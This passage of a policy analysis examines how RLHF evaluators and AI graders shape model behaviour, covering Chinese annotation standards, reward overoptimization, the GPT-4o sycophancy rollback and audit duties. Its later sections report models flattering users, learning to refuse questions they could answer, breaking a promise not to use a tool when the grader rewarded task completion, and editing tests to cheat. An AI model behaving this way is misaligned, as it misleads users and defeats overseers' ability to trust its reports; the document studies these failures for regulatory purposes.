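To count evaluators' errors, one must first decide what a correct judgment would be. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles that evaluators can play. Under the extension model, they should answer as the company's designers would. Under the evidence model, they help the company learn either a fact or what a community believes. Under the authority model, they decide the matter themselves as a representative sample of the public, and their verdict gives the company a reason to act even if it disagrees.

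Suppose ten evaluators consider whether an assistant should tell a certain joke about religion. Six find it too offensive, while the company's researchers think it is fine. If the evaluators' role is to extend the researchers' judgment, those six made a mistake. If their role is to provide evidence of community standards, nobody made a mistake, and the company has learned that many people would object. If they have the authority to decide, the assistant should stop telling the joke.

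The right quality check depends on the evaluators' role. Comparing their answers with the company's own makes sense only when they are supposed to extend its judgment. High agreement is a good sign when evaluators share a target, such as the designers' view or a fact, but it is a poor goal when they are supposed to represent a divided public. A law that required 80% agreement on every topic might improve judgments about arithmetic, but on questions of offence, companies could comply most easily by removing evaluators who hold the minority view.

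Two projects from 2022 handled their evaluators very differently. OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning InstructGPT to their own preferences, and they used 75% agreement with the researchers as a soft cut-off when choosing evaluators. Anthropic let its workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and did not filter them by agreement. The projects' agreement rates therefore measure different things, even though they look comparable.

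The relevance of published evaluator demographics also depends on the evaluators' role. OpenAI reported in 2022 that about half of its evaluators were Filipino or Bangladeshi nationals and about half were aged 25 to 34. Anthropic reported that 68% of the evaluators it hired were white, from an initial pool that was 82% white. These figures are central if evaluators are supposed to represent users or the public, but they are of little use for judging how well evaluators did their job if they only apply the company's views. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites research in which both the demographic mix of evaluators and the way their disagreements were handled changed the trained model's behaviour.

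Many instructions don't make clear whose standards evaluators should apply. OpenAI asked its evaluators to check that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" without saying whether to apply company policy, community standards or their own views. Coyne suggests that such vagueness may be one reason for low agreement. It also lets a company take credit for public input while removing evaluators who disagree with its staff. A regulator could check for this by comparing the company's public claims with its rules for selecting evaluators.

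### When a model does the judging

An AI grader can repeat the same mistake across thousands of training examples, even though it has no financial incentive to rush. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had small Qwen models solve school maths problems, judge their own answers without seeing the answer key, and train on the results. Over two rounds, the models' approval rate rose from 72% to 94%, while the share of answers that matched the key stayed at about 20%.

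The experiment deliberately kept accuracy low by suppressing step-by-step reasoning. With reasoning allowed, the gap between approval and accuracy was only about 9 to 13 points, so the danger is greatest on tasks that the model usually gets wrong. On those tasks, even when three graders from different model families all had to approve an answer, they accepted 55% of the wrong answers.

When the grader had to commit to its own answer before using the one it was checking, it approved 1.2% of wrong answers, compared with 72% when Zhou told it to recompute the solution while checking. A company could truthfully describe either procedure as "the grader works out the problem itself", so readers could not tell from that description which one it used.

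Graders can also teach a model to withhold things it knows. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". Among 750 training questions, one model correctly answered twelve about the capitals of former states, such as the Roman Empire. A strict AI grader rejected eleven of those answers. After training, the model refused to answer 98% of the new questions about former-state capitals whose answers it had known. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it answered 94% of those refused questions correctly.

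They confirmed the cause in a more lenient setup by changing only the verdicts on those twelve answers. The model refused 5% of questions about the capitals of former states when the grader accepted all twelve answers, and 90% when it rejected them all. Overall accuracy and the overall rate of "I don't know" did not reveal the loss. A majority vote of five graders did not prevent it, because the graders tended to reject the same answers. High agreement between AI graders may only show that they make the same errors.

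Testing the grader before training also has limits. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) cautions that AI graders given no examples are easy to exploit in mathematics, and a test could reveal such weaknesses. But *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) points out that training reinforces a flaw only if the model happens to produce answers that trigger it. Testing the grader alone shows which answers it will accept, but not whether the model will produce them.

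A rule about the hiring, training and pay of human evaluators would not cover judgments made by models. For Tülu 3, GPT-4o supplied the preference ratings for newly generated comparisons. A company could publish an accurate account of its human evaluators even if a model made most of the judgments. Developers often validate a grader by comparing it with human ratings, but if those ratings are unstable, as Ghafouri and colleagues warn, close agreement with them is weak evidence that the grader is reliable. The rule should therefore apply to any person or system whose judgment affects the reward.

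### Duties that the evidence supports

Companies that disclose their criteria for selecting evaluators should also state the role evaluators are meant to play. But the criteria would not show whether evaluators judged well once hired, because inconsistency is nearly impossible to predict from personal traits and capable people can still be misled.

The full instructions, along with a record of the time limits and what evaluators could see, are more useful than a summary of the instructions. An auditor could compare that record with the software the evaluators used. The instructions don't show how evaluators understood them, so the auditor would also have to interview evaluators and ask what they took "helpful" to mean.

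A company should disclose agreement rates only if it breaks them down by topic, corrects them for chance and also reports how often evaluators agree with themselves on repeated items. Those twelve questions about former capitals made up 1.6% of the training set, so an overall average would not have exposed the problem. A breakdown by topic might have missed it too, because few reporting forms would list former states as a separate topic. Even detailed agreement rates cannot reveal an error that all evaluators share.

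Comparing evaluators' judgments with expert answers can reveal errors that the evaluators share, provided that the experts have enough time and do not make the same mistakes. The company should run these tests on outputs from the finished model. In the programming experiment, evaluators misjudged 31% of programs before RLHF and 46% afterwards, so an early test would have understated the error rate. An auditor with process access could draw a fresh sample and pay independent experts to judge it. These tests are expensive, and they do not work for questions of value, where the answer depends largely on which expert is chosen.

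For AI graders, the company should give auditors the exact prompts, the version of the grading model, the approval threshold and the share of training judgments the grader supplied. The prompt alone is not enough, because in Yue and Vance's experiments with the same grader, the model lost none of its former-state capitals at the default threshold and nearly all of them at the strictest. Even with these details, auditors could not predict which of the grader's flaws the model would learn to exploit, so they would still have to test the trained model on questions whose answers the grader never supplied.

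## China: rules for the people who label training data

China's rules include several of the duties discussed so far. Companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public must train their evaluators, give them written instructions and explain those instructions to inspectors. Chinese standards call these people annotators and their judgments labels or annotations. The duties come from a binding 2023 regulation and from technical standards that took effect on 1 November 2025.

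### From the regulation to the standards

Seven government bodies issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* in July 2023, effective that August (English translation in AGORA, 2023). Article 8 requires providers to write clear, specific and feasible labelling rules, assess the quality of the labels, spot-check their accuracy and train the people who produce them. Under Article 19, providers must explain their labelling rules and the "source, scale, type" of their training data (CYRILLA's translation) to inspectors on request. Inspectors must keep any trade secrets they learn confidential. The regulator therefore has a legal right to some of the information that process access covers, but this does not make any of it public.

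The Measures don't specify how many labels a company should check or what labelers' training should contain. Two national standards provide more detail, GB/T 45654 on the basic safety of generative AI services and GB/T 45674 on data annotation. The "T" means that a standard is recommended. Tech Jacks Solutions lists four standards for generative AI as taking effect in 2025, and only the one on marking AI-generated content is mandatory.

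A company doesn't break the law just by departing from a recommended standard. But Article 17 requires any service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people to undergo a security assessment and file with the authorities, and the introduction to GB/T 45654 describes the standard as support for filing, testing and evaluation. A company could try to show in some other way that its labelling satisfies Article 8, but it would have to persuade an official who probably works from the standard. The standard is therefore likely to be close to compulsory for anyone launching a public chatbot. In January and February 2026 alone, 48 new services completed the filing process, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026).

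### What GB/T 45654 requires

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated the final text of the basic standard into English as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). The standard separates functional labels, used to teach a model to perform tasks, from safety labels, used to teach it to give safer answers.

| Duty | What an assessor checks |
|---|---|
| Train annotators in the law, the labelling rules, the tools and ways of verifying labels | Records of when the training took place, who took part, how, and what it covered |
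| Test annotators, authorise only those who pass, and retest them periodically | The test's rules, content and results |
| Use different people to label and to review within a task | At least ten sets of task assignments and work logs |
| Write separate rules for functional and safety labels | The rules themselves |
| Have a reviewer approve every safety label | Logs showing a manual review of each one |
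| Keep at least 90% of sampled outputs free of 31 listed risks | Answers to at least 1,000 test questions, judged once by people and once by software |

The company has to spot-check every batch of functional labels. If it finds inaccurate content, annotators must redo the batch, and if it finds illegal content, it must throw the batch away.

These duties are specific enough to check, because an assessor can ask for the test paper and the results. But the standard sets no pass mark. The test covers the law, the labelling rules, the tools, data security and the ability to spot risks, but not the subject of the answers, so someone who judges medical advice doesn't need to know any medicine. The standard also doesn't address pay or the time allowed for each item.

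The company may assess itself. Article 17 requires providers to carry out the security assessment, and GB/T 45654 is written mainly for providers, with regulators and outside evaluators as secondary users.

### What ten logs can miss

Suppose a company lets the same person label and review in one task out of ten. An assessor who draws ten logs at random has a 0.9 chance of finding each one in order, so the chance of missing the problem altogether is

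0.9¹⁰ = 0.35

or about 35%. The assessor would need 29 logs to bring that below 5%. If only one task in a hundred broke the rule, ten logs would miss it 90% of the time, and the assessor would need 299.

This calculation assumes a random draw. GB/T 45654 specifies random selection for several other checks, including those on data sources, but for the task logs it specifies only "no fewer than 10 sets". A company that picked its own logs could produce ten compliant ones even if it often broke the rule.

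Inspectors have little reason to check only a sample of tasks here. GB/T 45674 requires the labelling platform to record who did what and when, so a short program could compare the labeller's and reviewer's accounts on every task. The program would not catch two people sharing an account. It could flag a reviewer who approved hundreds of long answers in an hour, and an inspector could then interview that person.

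The output test has a different weakness, which is that its 90% threshold applies to all 31 risks together. A thousand questions are enough to estimate the overall rate, since a model whose true rate was 88% would reach 90% only about 3% of the time. But a model could pass while failing every question on some risks. The question bank needs at least 2,000 questions, including at least 50 for each of the 17 risks that concern socialist core values or discrimination. Each of the other 14, which include invasion of privacy and danger to someone's physical or mental health, needs only 20. If a bank of 2,000 had the minimum for nine of those 14, a model that failed all 180 of those questions and passed the rest would score 91%.

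A minimum score for each risk would close this gap. The regulator should also keep some assessment questions secret, because GB/T 45654 suggests that developers use a bank of risky questions to improve the model, and the same questions could appear in the assessment.

### Preference data in the annotation standard

GB/T 45674 deals with labelling in more depth. Its final Chinese text, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity technology—Generative artificial intelligence data annotation security specification* (2025), defines preference data annotation as scoring or ranking different answers to the same prompt, or a good and a bad example. According to a note, training then uses reinforcement learning or similar methods to make answers like the bad example less likely. The definition therefore covers the comparisons used in both RLHF and DPO.

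An appendix gives examples of good and bad answers. In one, someone planning a trip asks for an introduction to Beijing. The good answer describes the city's history and sights, while the bad one advises going to Nanjing instead, which the standard counts as unhelpful. In another, the good answer declines to help with downloading pirated software and the bad one offers links. One answer is clearly better in every example, so the examples don't help annotators choose between two reasonable answers that suit different people.

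The standard fits AI feedback less well. Its definition of annotation includes automated labelling, but the duties to train and test annotators make sense only for people. If a company uses a generative model to help with labelling, the standard requires the tool to comply with the laws on generative AI. It doesn't require the grader's prompt or approval threshold.

The standard changed a good deal between the draft of April 2024, which CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) translates, and the version now in force.

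| Subject | 2024 draft | Final standard |
|---|---|---|
| Safety labels as a share of all labels | Should be at least 30% | Should be at least 3% |
| Safety labels for each risk | No number | Should be at least 200 |
| Separation of roles in a task | Nobody may hold two roles | The labeller and the reviewer must be different people |
| Disputed labels | An arbitrator makes the final decision | The same |
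| Failed safety labels | Above 5%, the whole batch is void | The same |
| Checking annotators | Assessors question a random sample of them | Assessors examine records of their training, tests and work |

The standard gives no reason for cutting the share of safety labels from 30% to 3%. Plausible reasons include cost and the danger that a model trained on so many refusals would also refuse harmless requests. Even the 3% requirement is weak, because assessors look up the share but the results a company needs in order to pass do not include it. For datasets with fewer than about 207,000 labels, the minimum for each risk requires more safety labels than the 3% share does, since the minimums for all 31 risks add up to 6,200.

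The looser rule on roles would let an arbitrator decide a dispute about their own label. A company could prevent this at little cost, and most presumably will. Dropping the interviews is a bigger loss. A file can show that an annotator passed a test, but an assessor who talks to the annotator may discover that a supervisor supplied the answers, or that nobody understood the rule on medical advice.

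The 5% threshold gives a company good reason to prevent careless work, since a batch of 1,000 safety labels becomes unusable if 51 of them fail. It also gives the checker a reason to stop recording failures at 50. The standard reduces this pressure by assigning manual checks to people who did not work on the batch, but they may still work for the same firm and face the same deadline.

### Disagreement settled by a ruling

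When annotators disagree about an item, an arbitrator decides, and the company keeps a record of the decision. If the arbitrator accepts the label, it goes into the dataset; otherwise the company discards the item or sends it back for new labels. This works well for the pirated software, where one answer clearly breaks the rules, but badly where the disagreement is itself useful information.

Suppose ten annotators compare a blunt medical answer with a gentle one, and six prefer the gentle one. A reward model trained on all ten judgments would score the gentle answer only slightly higher. If an arbitrator instead rules for the gentle answer, the dataset records only that it won. A model fitted to that comparison alone would make the gap in scores as large as it could, as if all ten annotators had agreed. Other comparisons and limits on training will reduce the gap, but the four judgments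 in favor of the blunt answer will have no effect on it.

In Coyne's terms, the standard gives annotators the job of extending someone else's judgment. They learn the rules, pass a test on them and apply them, and a senior person corrects them when they differ. Such corrections make sense under that arrangement, but much less sense if a company then claims that its assistant reflects what users want.

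An inspector could still use the arbitration records to count the disputes on each topic and see where the instructions were unclear or people's values differed. But the standard doesn't require a company to have more than one person label an item, keep each annotator's original choice for comparison, or calculate an agreement rate. A company that assigns each item to one annotator will have few disputes to record. Agreement wouldn't prove accuracy, since annotators can share a mistake, but a regulator could learn a lot from a sample of items that several people had judged independently. Keeping those judgments would take little extra effort because the platform already logs the work.

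### What counts as safe

The 31 risks include gender discrimination, promotion of terrorism and disclosure of personal information, as well as incitement to overthrow the socialist system and harm to the national image. In its note on the draft, CSET points out that this idea of safety includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule and unflattering portrayals of China.

GB/T 45654 also requires a bank of questions that the model should answer, covering subjects such as China's political system, history and heroic martyrs. The model may refuse no more than 5% of these, so it can't pass by avoiding politics. On another bank, of questions it should refuse, it must refuse at least 95%. Annotators therefore have to teach it which answers about the political system are acceptable, as well as when to refuse.

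A 90% pass rate therefore measures both protection from harm and political conformity, and an accurate answer about an official's misconduct could lower the rate. The required review of every safety label makes it easier to catch labels that approve dangerous medical advice and labels that approve criticism of the government. Another country could adopt the tests, logs and separation of roles with a different list of risks, but it would have to decide who writes the list and who may challenge it, because inspection makes a company follow its instructions more closely, whatever they contain.

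### Companion apps and the pursuit of approval

In April 2026 five agencies issued separate rules for AI services that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction. The rules, which took effect on 15 July, ban virtual partners and virtual relatives for minors and require providers to remind people of the time after every two hours of continuous use. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) summarises the rules article by article.

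Two provisions are directly relevant to training a model for users' approval. Providers may not cater to users so much that it causes emotional dependence or addiction and damages users' real relationships. They also may not design a service to induce addiction or replace real social contact.

Suppose a companion app trains its model on users' ratings. A lonely user gives five stars to "you don't need anyone but me" and two stars to a suggestion to call a friend. Preference training makes the first kind of reply more common, even if nobody at the company intended it. To prove a breach of the ban on catering, a regulator would probably have to link the replies to dependence and then to a damaged relationship, which is difficult to do in any one user's case. The ban on addictive design is easier to enforce if the inspector can see the training records. A reward that goes up with the length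 of each session would be strong evidence that the company was trying to keep users on the app longer.

The rules also bar providers from training on interaction data that contain sensitive personal information unless they have separate consent or another legal basis. Conversations with a companion are likely to contain a lot of this information. Providers must also label their training data in line with Chinese legal requirements, so the annotation standard is relevant here too.

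A provider must submit a safety assessment when it launches such a service, and also if it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The assessment covers how the provider processed its training data. Provincial regulators review the reports each year and may inspect a provider that has not done an assessment. Fines for serious violations run from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $15,000), and up to 200,000 yuan if the violation harmed someone's life or health. These fines are very small for a large company, so the power to order a service to stop matters far more.

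The rules exclude customer service, question answering and work assistants that involve no continuing emotional interaction. They therefore don't cover an office assistant that praises bad business plans, although the same kind of training can produce both this fault and the ones the rules address.

### Enforcement so far

Chinese regulators have been active in 2026, but mostly on matters other than the labelling of training data. In March the internet regulator in Wuxi summoned a company that had neither registered its AI application nor carried out the required safety evaluations (MLex, *AI company in China's Jiangsu summoned over registration breach as oversight tightens*, 2026). In April the national regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned the operators of three ByteDance products over the labels that tell viewers a picture or video came from AI (Jiang, *China regulator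 flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps*, 2026). English-language reports often use the word "labelling" for the labelling of training data too, but the ByteDance case did not concern that.

That month the Cyberspace Administration also began a national campaign against the misuse of AI. *Chinas Internetaufsicht zieht Bilanz der KI-Kampagne* (王, 2026) reports that it had removed more than 14,000 AI products by July. The campaign targeted unregistered models, inadequate safety reviews and data poisoning, among other problems, and the regulator took down nine open-source datasets. DeepSeek responded by adding checks for anomalies when it collects and prepares data. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reports that by September the services behind Doubao, Yuanbao, Qwen and Ernie Bot had tightened their review of training content and outputs. This account comes from the regulator,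 and it is unclear from it whether the companies changed anything about their annotators. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) attributes the year's tougher enforcement to the marking of AI-generated content and to new rules for particular sectors.

None of these reports describes a penalty for untrained annotators, for combining the roles of labeller and reviewer, or for missing arbitration records. This is only weak evidence that nobody checks, because an official who finds a fault during filing can ask the company to correct it before launch, and the public would never hear of it. Still, CSET doubts that the stricter parts of GB/T 45654 can be enforced while Chinese companies compete fiercely and update their models quickly. The authorities could help show whether the rules are enforced by publishing how many filings they return for labelling faults and which faults they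 find, which they could do without revealing any company's trade secrets.

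## When the reward is not what people want

Even careful, well-informed evaluators can produce a bad reward. The reward model may fail to capture what they prefer, and what they prefer may differ from what is good for users. Comparing the reward model's predictions with new human judgments can reveal the first problem but not the second.

### What a comparison leaves out

In the earlier example from Casper and colleagues, answer A wins 60% of the comparisons, although its average value is 1 and answer B's is 4. Each comparison records only which answer won, not by how much.

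Training magnifies the error. Suppose the starting model gives each answer half the time, so its answers are worth 2.5 on average. A's score is only about 0.4 higher than B's. But with the KL penalty β at 0.1, the best policy gives A 98% of the time, and the average value falls to about 1.05. More comparisons of the same kind wouldn't help, because they would only confirm the 60% figure.

Disagreement between people can produce the same data. Suppose A is a short answer and B is a long one, and 60% of evaluators always prefer short answers while the other 40% always prefer long ones. A again wins 60% of the comparisons, the reward model learns the same scores, and the policy gives short answers 98% of the time. Two users in five almost always get the answer they like less. Changing the scores can't fix this. If the two answers score equally, the policy keeps its even starting mix, and everyone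 gets the wrong length half the time.

The company needs more than the comparisons to tell these cases apart. Asking evaluators how much better the winner was would reveal the problem with B, and recording who made each choice would reveal the two groups. Casper and colleagues cite a proof that pairwise choices alone cannot identify a mixture of different people's rewards. Adapting the assistant to each user would work well for answer length but badly for advice about a quarrel, where each side would like to hear that it was right.

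### Training too hard on an imperfect score

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the classic measurement of what happens when a developer optimizes too hard against a reward model. Paying people to judge enough answers would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores as the truth. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. They then selected answers that the smaller models scored highly and scored those answers with the large model.

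One of their methods was best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes n answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. A larger n means harder optimisation and a larger KL divergence from the starting model, equal to log n − (n − 1)/n. Writing d for the square root of that divergence, they found that

true reward = d(a − b·d)

where a and b depend on the size of the reward model and its training data, and the starting model's reward is zero. Take the invented values a = 1 and b = 0.1. Quality rises to a peak of 2.5 at d = 5, falls to 1.6 at d = 8 and is back at its starting level at d = 10. (Real best-of-n sampling doesn't get that far. Choosing from 60,000 answers, the most the researchers tried, gives a d of about 3.2.)

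The small reward model's score kept rising while the true reward fell. At d = 8, a company that watched only that score would see steady progress, even though the true reward had lost more than a third of its peak improvement.

Part of the explanation is that picking the highest-scoring answer favors answers whose scores are too high by chance. If a reward model's random errors vary as much as true quality does, an answer that scores 2 points above average is typically only 1 point better than average. Under the simplest assumptions about those errors, though, a higher score would still mean a better answer on average, so this effect explains disappointing gains but not a decline. A decline requires the errors to get worse as the search goes on. One likely reason they do is that the policy moves towards answers unlike those the reward model learned from. Casper and colleagues note that language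 models trained without a KL penalty often write nonsense.

With reinforcement learning, the true reward followed a similar curve, d(a − b·log d), but training needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement. A KL figure is therefore of little use for judging over-optimisation unless the company also names its method. In these experiments, the KL penalty worked much like stopping the training early. It did not improve the true reward available at a given KL divergence, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

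The GPT-3 models they used are long obsolete, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same pattern for DPO and similar methods, which don't train a separate reward model. The curve found for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods, with GPT-4's judgements used as a proxy for true quality. Correcting for the tendency to reward longer answers did not remove the problem. A company therefore can't escape over-optimisation by dropping the reward model.

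Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far a developer can safely push with a given amount of data. A 70-billion-parameter model stood in for people and supplied between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Up to constants, the best achievable improvement grew like

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the developer allows. Once K passes roughly log M, moving further gains nothing and risks over-optimisation. Data also helps slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies the cost of labelling by 500, but under the bare formula it raises the improvement by only about 40%. A plain logarithm fitted some of the results almost as well, so the exact shape is less certain than the slow growth. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested the formula with human judgments or by training a policy.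 They also cite work showing that combining several reward models reduces over-optimisation.

All these experiments used a model's judgments in place of people's and treated them as the truth, so they measure only the gap between the reward score and that model's approval. If the model rated flattering answers highly, the experiments would count those answers as good.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. The company withdrew the update within days because it was sycophantic. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the update had focused too much on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, gave a much fuller account. It said that the updated model flattered users, validated doubts, fuelled anger, encouraged impulsive actions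 and reinforced negative emotions.

OpenAI trained the model on several weighted reward signals at once, including whether an answer was correct, safe and helpful and whether users liked it. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It also changed the use of memory and included fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

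A small change in weights can have this effect. Suppose a flattering answer scores 1 point below an honest one on the main signal and 2 points above it on user ratings. With weights of 0.8 on the main signal and 0.2 on user ratings, the flattering answer scores 0.4 points lower overall. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, it scores 0.2 points higher, and training starts to encourage flattery. These numbers are invented because neither post gives the real weights.

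Before the release, the update generally did well in OpenAI's automated tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality. The company's safety tests dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. In an A/B test, which compares the reactions of users given a new version with those of other users, the people who tried the update seemed to like it. Some staff who had spent time talking to the model said that it "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style and did not explicitly name sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but no test in its release process measured it. The company had to weigh its testers' doubts against its users' approval, and it launched the update.

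The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI limited the damage by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI promised to treat personality, hallucination and deception as possible reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was a tester's impression and the A/B results looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, try some updates on volunteers first, and test more closely whether models follow its published principles. It would announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations. The first post had promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and to let users choose between personalities. That choice addresses differences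 in taste, but users could still pick the personality that flatters them most.

### What would have caught it

A sycophancy test is the measure most likely to have helped, since the fault was obvious within two days of general use. But OpenAI overrode a warning from its testers, and it might have overridden a poor test result too. The company would have needed to decide in advance what result would stop the launch.

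A public list of reward signals would have shown that user ratings had been added, and a sceptical outsider might have asked about flattery. But the list probably wouldn't have been enough, since OpenAI's staff knew about both the new signal and the risk, and still misjudged the combination. Testing how well a reward model predicted users' ratings could have given false reassurance, because a model that has learned that people like agreement predicts those ratings well. The A/B test had the same weakness, because it measured users' approval of a model trained partly on that approval.

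OpenAI had already published a specification that discouraged sycophancy. The specification did not prevent the update, but it gave everyone a clear standard for calling the update a failure.

The timing of any duty also matters. This was one of several updates to an existing model, OpenAI did not announce it in advance, and the release notes said too little about the changes. A law that applied only to new models would not have covered it. A duty to record testers' objections, and the reasons for overruling them, would have taken very little work. It would have required an executive to sign a decision to ignore the warning, although the record would not have identified the fault.

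All of this depends on the company's own account. The company did not publish the weights, the test results or a measured rate of sycophancy, so outsiders cannot check the diagnosis.

### Measuring sycophancy from outside

Outsiders can measure sycophancy directly. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek. They used three sets of prompts to calculate how often each model endorsed what a user had done or planned to do.

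| Prompts | Number | People who endorsed the action | Models, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| General requests for advice | 3,027 | 39% | 48% higher |
| Reddit posts whose authors other users had judged to be in the wrong | 2,000 | 0%, by selection | 51% |
| Statements about harmful acts, such as deception or forgery | 6,560 | No human figure | 47% |

A Reddit user asked whether it was wrong to leave rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins. As The Decoder recounts, the top human reply said visitors should take their rubbish home because there were no bins. GPT-4o said it was not wrong, praised the person's intention to clean up and criticised the park.

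A regulator who wanted to turn this measure into a limit would have to define it more precisely. "48% higher" than 39% could mean 58% or 87%. The paper's charts label each model with its difference from the human rate, which suggests 48 percentage points, or 87%. The rate also leaves out answers that neither endorse nor reject the action clearly. On the advice questions, the typical model gave a clear verdict in only about 885 of 3,027 cases. A company could therefore lower its rate by making its model hedge whenever it would have agreed, even though Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral replies as approval.

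They also ran experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either took their side or did not. Those who talked to the sycophantic version felt about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or repair the relationship. The effects were larger when people imagined themselves in a conflict and read a single reply. Telling participants that the advice came from an AI made them trust it less but did not reduce its influence, so labelling the chatbot as an AI would not solve the problem.

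People also rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15% higher in quality and were 13% more willing to come back. This is direct evidence of a gap between what people approve of and what benefits them, and helps explain how an A/B test can favour a worse model. The study's comparison chatbot disagreed with users, so part of the difference may come from criticism making people more apologetic. All participants were in the United States, and companies have since replaced the models tested. Cheng and colleagues expect market forces to do little about sycophancy and suggest that regulators require behavioural audits before release. US state attorneys general have since written to AI companies about sycophancy.

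### Models that follow the grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt the assumption behind pre-release testing that a model that behaves well under test will behave well elsewhere. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, studied whether models learn to do what their grader rewards, even when users or developers want something else. A grader here is any automated process that scores a model's outputs. As long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, a model that follows the grader behaves the same way as one that follows the developer, so ordinary tests cannot tell them apart.

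The researchers separated what the grader rewards from what OpenAI's leadership wants by changing what the model believed. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts in which OpenAI's grader rewarded single quotation marks in code but OpenAI's leadership wanted double ones. A second copy learned the reverse. If the first copy then writes single quotation marks and the second writes double ones, the model is following the grader. Researchers had previously used similar documents to create a model with a hidden objective for auditors to find.

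The documents described what each party wanted but not how an AI behaved, so the model had no behaviour to copy. They also always set two parties against each other, because in earlier trials that mentioned only one party's wishes, models often assumed that the others wanted the same thing. To check the method, the researchers trained three models, one each to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified the party a model had been trained to please, but the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four sets of tasks.

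They then applied the method to four versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, saved at different stages of one training run. The run aimed to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions favored the grader more in conflicts with users, leadership and an invented EU law. Their behavior changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader.

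The most worrying result is about honesty. A supervisor made the model promise not to use a file-editing tool, which it then needed to finish its task. The table shows how often the model broke its promise, depending on which behaviour the documents said the grader rewarded. In each case, the documents said OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
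|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version had broken its promise about as often before it saw any documents, so the documents did not make it dishonest. They made it honest when it believed that honesty would score well, even though its developer supposedly preferred a finished task. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed a similar pattern.

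The researchers also tested models trained by Redwood Research, another safety organisation. The training had led these models to cheat on coding tasks by editing the tests. On one coding choice, the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, the shift was 15 points for the cheating version and 2 for the original.

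This is good evidence that training can make a model more responsive to its grader, but it comes from one run and mostly short coding tasks. The versions of o3 were not the finished product, and the run was not ordinary preference training, so the effect may differ in size in a chatbot trained on human ratings. Fine-tuning on the documents may also have changed the models in other ways. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust the method extensively before it worked reliably, and they warn that a negative result on a new model could mean that the documents had failed to change its beliefs. A law should not yet require models to pass this test, but it could require developers to keep intermediate versions of their models, which auditors would need to repeat the comparison.

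### Duties a law could impose

Four duties follow fairly directly from these failures.

| Duty | What it would reveal | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| List the reward signals and their weights | What the company trains for, and when it adds a source such as user ratings | How the signals combine in the finished model |
| Report tests of the reward model | Where scores depart from people's judgments | Harmful answers that people like |
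| Test for sycophancy before each release | How often the model endorses users who are in the wrong | The cause, and behaviour that changes outside tests |
| Publish a specification of intended behaviour | What the company says it wants | Whether the model complies |

A list of weights would be easy to misread, because a weight's effect depends on the scale of its signal. Ratings from 0 to 10 with a weight of 1 have the same effect as ratings from 0 to 1 with a weight of 10. A more useful disclosure would be how often the winner changes when the company scores a fixed set of answers with and without each signal. In the invented example above, the flattering answer wins when user ratings are included at a weight of 0.4 and loses when they are left out. The company could publish the names of the signals and give the weights to an auditor in confidence. For DPO, the equivalent is a list of the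 sources of preference pairs and each source's share of the total.

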